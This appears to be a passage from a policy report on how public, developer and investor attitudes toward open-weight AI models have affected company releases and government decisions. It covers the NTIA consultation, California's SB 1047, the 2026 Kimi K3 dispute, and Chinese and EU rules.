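Investors' behaviour is another way to assess what open releases mean economically. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the economist Daniel Björkegren examined 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He tracked how the yield on long-term US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. The yield fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open release.

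In theory, people who expect to be much richer, or expect a catastrophe, have less reason to save, so they buy fewer bonds and yields rise. This could mean that open releases made investors expect faster growth or more extreme outcomes, while closed releases had the opposite effect. Björkegren also suggests more ordinary explanations. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains across more companies, or expect those companies to borrow to build their own systems.

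The difference between open and closed releases did not seem to depend on how good the models were, and among open models it made no clear difference whether they came from China. This is some evidence that investors care about openness itself. But he is cautious about the cause, because the open and closed releases may have coincided with other news that moved the market. The release windows also overlap heavily, since 47 releases with windows of 31 trading days make 1,457 window days in a period of about 700 trading days. His regression assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add up, and with this much overlap, small errors in that assumption could matter. The rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones.

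Björkegren found that shares in American technology companies linked to AI may have done slightly worse around open releases, but the result was too noisy for him to rely on. Worse performance would be expected if free models reduced the profits of companies that sell closed ones, and it would support the idea that firms publish models to weaken rivals. None of his findings show why any particular company published a model.

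### Evidence that would show norms mattered

The strongest evidence that these attitudes changed what companies release would be a company giving up money to follow a norm. DeepSeek comes closest among the large developers, but nobody outside the company knows how much it could have earned by keeping R1 closed. No leading American laboratory has published its best model while selling access to that model and staying ahead of its rivals. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it released a better model, and Meta published Muse Spark after falling behind.

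Timing could also help show whether criticism changes companies' decisions. If it does, releases should follow protests, petitions or resignations even when no competitor has moved. Leahy's decision in 2019 fits this pattern, as does Meta's change to the Llama licence in 2024, though Meta probably also wanted more developers to use its models. Altman's remark after R1 does not. Users who protested about GPT-4o got the service back within days, but those who later asked for its weights got no answer, which suggests that OpenAI responds faster to customers than to arguments about openness.

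Internal documents would be even more useful. Minutes could show that norms affected business decisions if they recorded executives discussing the loss of staff over a closed release, or choosing a licence because developers had rejected an earlier one. The emails made public so far mention recruitment, rivals and funding. But lawyers chose many of them to win a case, and may have left out messages about colleagues' principles because they were less useful in court.

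Researchers could also compare companies in similar commercial positions that employ different numbers of former academics. If those with more former academics published more models, or switched to open licences sooner, business interest alone would be hard put to explain the difference. The comparison would need many companies, because a difference between just two could easily come from their founders' own views.

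The evidence that the general public influenced these decisions is weaker than the evidence that researchers and developers did. When companies explain a release, they mostly address developers, investors and governments. Worry about misuse has led them to delay releases, add safety training and test deliberately altered models, but most of the people who pressed for those steps were specialists.

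A better test may come if Meta's next model overtakes its competitors. Zuckerberg's argument about power would then apply more strongly, because Meta alone would have a model that capable. But Meta would have less commercial reason to give the model away, because customers would pay for it.

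## Have these attitudes changed what governments do?

Governments learn what people think about open models mainly from those who write to officials, sign letters or petitions, or visit in person. In the United States, these have mostly been companies, startups and campaign groups, and most have defended open release. American officials have so far placed almost no restrictions on it, though some already favoured openness before anyone lobbied them.

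### The consultation of 2024

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for written comments in early 2024 and received 332 from trade groups, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals.

Dean Ball, who later helped write the September 2024 poll on California's AI bill, gave all the comments, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus each estimated that about 80% of the comments were broadly favourable to open models. Ball did not check the estimates by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70%. He thought ambiguous replies might explain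 the difference of about 33 comments. He favours openness and had submitted a comment himself, so his lower estimate helps his credibility.

The supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Civil Liberties Union, which seldom agree on regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions either. Almost all the organisations that did were AI safety non-profits.

The "favourable" views varied widely. Many supporters thought the most capable models should be closed at first, with open equivalents released later. Others wanted openness with "appropriate safeguards". Ball thought this phrase let them avoid the trade-off, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that strangers have already downloaded.

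The poll of American voters from September 2023 found 47% against open sourcing powerful models and 23% in favour. Both results can be right. If the commenters came from a population divided like those voters, supporters would need to have been nearly five times as likely to write as opponents to produce Ball's 70–30 split ([70 ÷ 30] ÷ [23 ÷ 47] = 4.8), and about eight times as likely to produce an 80–20 split. Neither ratio is surprising, because a startup that builds on open models could lose its business to a ban, while a voter who feels uneasy about powerful models gains little from writing to an unfamiliar agency. Many comments also came from organisations, and a chamber of commerce counts as one reply however many firms it represents.

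In a July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, and instead collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. It assessed marginal risk and concluded that the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Most commenters had wanted this outcome, but the agency based it on a lack of proof of harm, so better proof could reverse it. Safety groups did not get the restrictions they had argued for, but the NTIA did recommend the monitoring they had also requested.

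### California's SB 1047

The NTIA's report came out during a fight in California over SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, test for catastrophic abilities and be able to shut a model down. The state could sue a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or comparable damage.

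Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so a strict reading of the shutdown rule would have made it illegal to publish the weights of any covered model. They also objected that the developer might have been liable for what strangers did after retraining the model. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter against it from about 140 startups. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI raised concerns in a joint letter to Wiener. Ball objected to funding the new regulator through fees and fines on AI companies, which he called "a recipe for regulatory capture".

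Wiener changed the bill in response to several of these objections. He limited the shutdown duty to copies a developer still controlled, and shifted responsibility for a retrained model to anyone who spent at least $10 million retraining it. He also dropped the new agency. These changes are the clearest case of open-source developers changing the text of legislation, because they addressed problems that hardly anyone else had.

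The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Less than two weeks earlier, he had said at a technology conference that he worried about its chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. In his veto message he gave other reasons, objecting that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

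Open-source groups can therefore claim some credit for the veto, but Newsom's stated reasons were awkward for them. He criticised the $100 million threshold that kept most open models out of the bill, so a law built on his argument could cover more open-source AI than SB 1047 did. OpenAI, Google and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Newsom was not following public opinion, since most Californians supported the bill in polls that described both sides' arguments.

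In 2025 Ball worked at the White House on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-source and open-weight models. He already supported such models, so the 332 letters were not needed to change his mind.

### Kimi K3 and the White House

The administration's support faced a harder test when the best open models were Chinese. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). The model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Moonshot offered K3 to customers first and scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July, so most of the argument over whether Americans should be allowed to download it took place before they could.

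Parts of the administration had wanted to act against Chinese models for a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, lists four plans from 2025, all blocked by officials who worried about stifling innovation. Sriram Krishnan, one of the officials who had resisted restrictions, had since left the White House. K3 revived the idea, and other proposals followed.

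| Option | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist | Cut off American access to a laboratory's models unless the user has a licence | Officials dropped it in 2025; the Treasury secretary raised it again in July 2026 |
| Security advisory | Warn companies against Chinese models without forbidding them | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
| Executive order on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
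| Supply-chain rules | Use existing powers over foreign technology against Chinese open models | Commerce circulated drafts in 2025; officials dropped them |
| Cloud ban | Stop American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers | Officials discussed it in summer 2026 and backed off |
| Disclosure rule | Make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models | Officials were still discussing it in November 2026 |

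Anonymous officials gave differing accounts of how close any of this came to happening. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account in which the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating sanctions, a blacklist and the cloud ban. Politico's sources said senior officials discussed the matter on 20 July but did not seriously consider an outright ban, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can rule out banning every Chinese model and still consider punishing one company.

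By the end of that week, officials were talking mostly about theft. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, saying it had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he distinguished this from ordinary distillation, which he called vital to open innovation. The accusation let the administration threaten a Chinese company without attacking open weights in general.

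The security case against K3 was weaker at that point. On 23 July the American and British government testing institutes reported that its hacking abilities were well below those of other leading models.

### The startups' letter

On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group with nearly 200 member companies, wrote to the administration asking it not to restrict access to foreign open-weight models. Its members include Y Combinator and Proton, a Swiss email company, so they are not a cross-section of American startups.

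Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA': startups pressionam Trump contra restrições sobre modelos da China* (2026), in Portuguese, gives the fullest account of the startups' lobbying. The association argued that losing Chinese models would act as a tax on intelligence and entrench the largest companies. One of its five principles was that American developers should stay free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. By contrast, most of the safety experts surveyed in 2023 wanted companies to have to show that releasing a powerful model was safe.

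The startups accepted that federal agencies could set tougher requirements for models controlled from adversary countries such as China when the models run in government systems or critical infrastructure. They did not want those requirements to apply to a company merely because it ran public weights on American servers. Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps a hospital's records out of China, but it does not remove any fault or political bias that the developer trained into the model.

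The association also cited a survey of founders connected with Y Combinator, in which almost half the companies that replied ran most of their live operations on open-weight models. Founders who depend on open models had more reason to answer, so the true share is probably lower. Suhail Doshi, who founded the startup Particle, told Politico that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and be great for Anthropic. He may be right about some of them, but many startups could presumably pay more for a closed or American model. Half the developers in SlashData's survey in May already used both open and closed models.

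### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

Larger companies joined in two days later, on 24 July, when Microsoft and 24 other organisations published a letter. It begins with the 1980s, when "early open-source software pioneers" challenged the idea that companies had to control their code tightly. The signers wrote that open-source software now supports most of the internet and gave American engineers a shared foundation to build on. They asked the government to pay for computing power and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

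The letter's history is selective. Nobody called software "open source" until 1998. The movement of the 1980s was Richard Stallman's free software campaign, which was about users' rights rather than American leadership. Linux, the movement's best-known success, began in Finland. The signers drew on the campaign's prestige but replaced its argument with one about competition, customer choice and national strength, which was more likely to persuade the Trump administration. They didn't say that anybody has a right to a model's weights, or commit themselves to publishing anything.

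The letter was more candid about risk than many campaign documents. Its signers acknowledged that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation were among the first 25 signers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the main sellers of closed models, were missing from the list (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon signed later, and Anthropic had not signed by 3 August.

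Reports give different numbers of signers because the list kept growing. IT-Online printed 77 names around 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and a day later Microsoft put the total above 270. The signers are easy to confuse with Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that launched on 27 July and grew to more than 230 members. The growth of the list shows how quickly the position became safe to hold, but it is little evidence of how strongly the later signers held it, since they gave up nothing by signing.

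Most signers also stood to gain, including some besides the chip makers and cloud companies. DoorDash, for example, signed, and its co-founder says it sends some internal tasks to Kimi.

Employees of the leading laboratories published a different appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. In it, 1,324 of them, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to deliberately pace automated AI development. Their request is much closer to what the public tells pollsters about speed than anything in the companies' letter. It does not directly conflict with open weights, but any attempt to set a pace would have to deal with models that anyone can download and improve.

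### What companies said in private

OpenAI's position remained unclear after it signed. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to limit Chinese open models. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

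The companies described their positions differently. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights, though he openly supported stronger chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both had a role. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. When reporters pressed him on a ban the day before the letter came out, he repeated that OpenAI believed in access, which Fortune (2026) interpreted as opposing a ban without quite saying so.

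The letter and the reported lobbying can both be genuine. Shepard (2026) noticed that the signers never mentioned China or Moonshot. A company could sincerely oppose restrictions on American open models, which it might publish itself, and still want Chinese ones kept out of its market. Leaving out China and Moonshot made the letter easy to sign, but it also makes a signature poor evidence of what a company wanted done about K3.

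Both sides had money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public while cheap Chinese models pushed prices down. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the fight was mostly about money and market power. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, but the two companies were on opposite sides of the dispute it was covering, so the lawsuit gives the newspaper no obvious reason to favour either.

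### What the administration decided

Trump signed an order on 3 June for a voluntary framework under which the government would test advanced models before release. Officials showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with leading abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't restrict open models after release. Developers can submit a closed model for a review of up to 30 days, during which only a few of their own employees may use it.

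The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nvidia staff had taken part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. No comparable meeting with ordinary users or independent safety groups has been reported.

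Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy gave Axios a sensible reason to leave out Chinese models, saying that a framework built on cooperation "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But the exemption also covers American open models, whose makers would probably have cooperated. Meta published Muse Spark Open ten weeks later, after its own tests. The framework leaves out the models that most need checking before release, since nobody can recall them afterward.

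The decision may not be final. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Congress has moved in a similar direction. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Representative Gabe Evans introduced on 27 August, would have the Commerce Department identify and help remove barriers to using American open models. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from adversary countries, covering data security, censorship and help with weapons, but the bill would not ban anything. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act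 Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a press release from his office. *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, lists it as still in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members arrive in January.

Only models developed by Americans qualify for the bill's support, although the Open Source Definition has no rule about where software comes from. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *GT Voice*, called the bill a double standard. The newspaper has an interest in making this criticism, but the bill does treat openness as a national asset, which free-software programmers did not.

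Some members of Congress want stricter limits. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed barring government contractors from using Chinese models, while supporting an American open ecosystem. The Pentagon already bars its contractors from using DeepSeek.

### China

China's government has promoted open source for longer than it has promoted AI chatbots. Its 2021 five-year plan was the first to mention open source. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" plan encouraged universities to count open-source contributions toward students' credits and lecturers' records. This would give contributors formal recognition, which Robert Merton thought was why scientists share their work. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, while Washington was arguing over K3, President Xi Jinping promoted cheap, open AI to other countries.

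Chinese developers seem to have adopted open release first, and officials followed their lead. DeepSeek was publishing its models before it was famous. Its founder met the premier on the day R1 came out and Xi a month later. The state then had good reasons to approve, because free models attract foreign users who might otherwise have gone to American companies.

Official enthusiasm has limits. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing, too, was considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft would control deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or an API. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases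 or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

The exemption covers models that people have already downloaded, which no government could recall anyway. A new model is not public until its developer publishes it, so the simplified licence would presumably apply at that point. If so, Chinese officials could delay or refuse the release of a particularly capable model, a power American officials have not claimed over open weights. How often Chinese officials would use this power is unknown. American officials worry that Americans will come to depend on Chinese models, and Chinese officials worry about giving away technology that rivals could use. Either concern could lead to fewer open releases.

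No reliable poll shows what the Chinese public thinks about these issues. Chinese developers' motives are better documented. They include reputation, recruitment and foreign customers, and for now they happen to suit state policy.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the most explicit legal advantage to open models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to regulators, give information about their models to the firms that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two requirements but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

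Open-source organisations had campaigned for this. In 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Creative Commons jointly asked EU lawmakers to avoid burdening people who share models. France, where Mistral is based, also resisted strict rules on the models themselves. The result reflects an argument specific to open source, that people who can inspect a model need less paperwork from its maker.

The law's relief for open models does not extend to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must run safety evaluations and report incidents whether or not the weights are open. Lawmakers thus accepted the view of many safety specialists that the most capable models deserve equal caution, but did not ban their publication.

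The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also define "open" strictly. A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts commercial use or, like Llama's, requires large companies to ask permission. The Open Source Initiative had objected to such terms for two years, and calling a model open source without meeting the standard now has legal consequences in Europe. Even open developers must publish a summary of their training data, which partly meets the demands of critics of weights-only releases, although a summary is far less than the data itself.

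### Whose opinion reached the decision-makers?

Companies had the most visible influence on the American decisions of 2026. The Times reported that the administration retreated after an outcry from Silicon Valley, which is consistent with the order of events. But the White House had supported open weights in its 2025 plan, and officials had blocked four restrictions before either July letter was written. China was also threatening reprisals, and people in the industry expected no harsh measures before Xi's visit in September. The letters may have mainly strengthened officials who already agreed with them.

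Political spending alone did not determine policy. Brockman had given $26 million to Trump's political fund in January, but if OpenAI did want Chinese models kept out, that had not happened by December. Any two laboratories would also have struggled to outspend a coalition that included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

Developers reached officials mostly through organisations that could afford to lobby, such as Y Combinator, Mozilla and Hugging Face. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the Open Source Initiative mentions its replies to two White House consultations and argues that restrictions would push startups toward a few proprietary suppliers. It also cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That claim is weak because users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, but officials running consultations respond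 well to claims of this kind. Developers did best on technical questions, such as the shutdown rule in SB 1047 and the paperwork in the AI Act, where they could show lawmakers how a clause would fail.

Public opinion is much harder to find in these decisions. Most Americans want the government to test powerful models before release. The June order goes partway toward that, but the framework is voluntary and secret, and it excludes open models. Nearly two-thirds of Americans would make it illegal to export powerful models to adversaries, but no official has proposed applying such a ban to published weights. Politicians could fairly reply that few voters have a settled view on weights.

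Elections may give the public more say. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that month in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Democratic voters are more likely than Republicans to want regulation. But legislators can't tell from a vote cast over a data center or a lost job what the voter wants done about open weights, and the new committee chairs will probably hear about open weights from the same companies as before.

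In November Reuters reported that Trump administration officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by The Straits Times). Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to say so on its website. The rule would depend on public opinion, because it would work only if customers minded enough to complain or leave. Nobody has published a poll asking whether they would.
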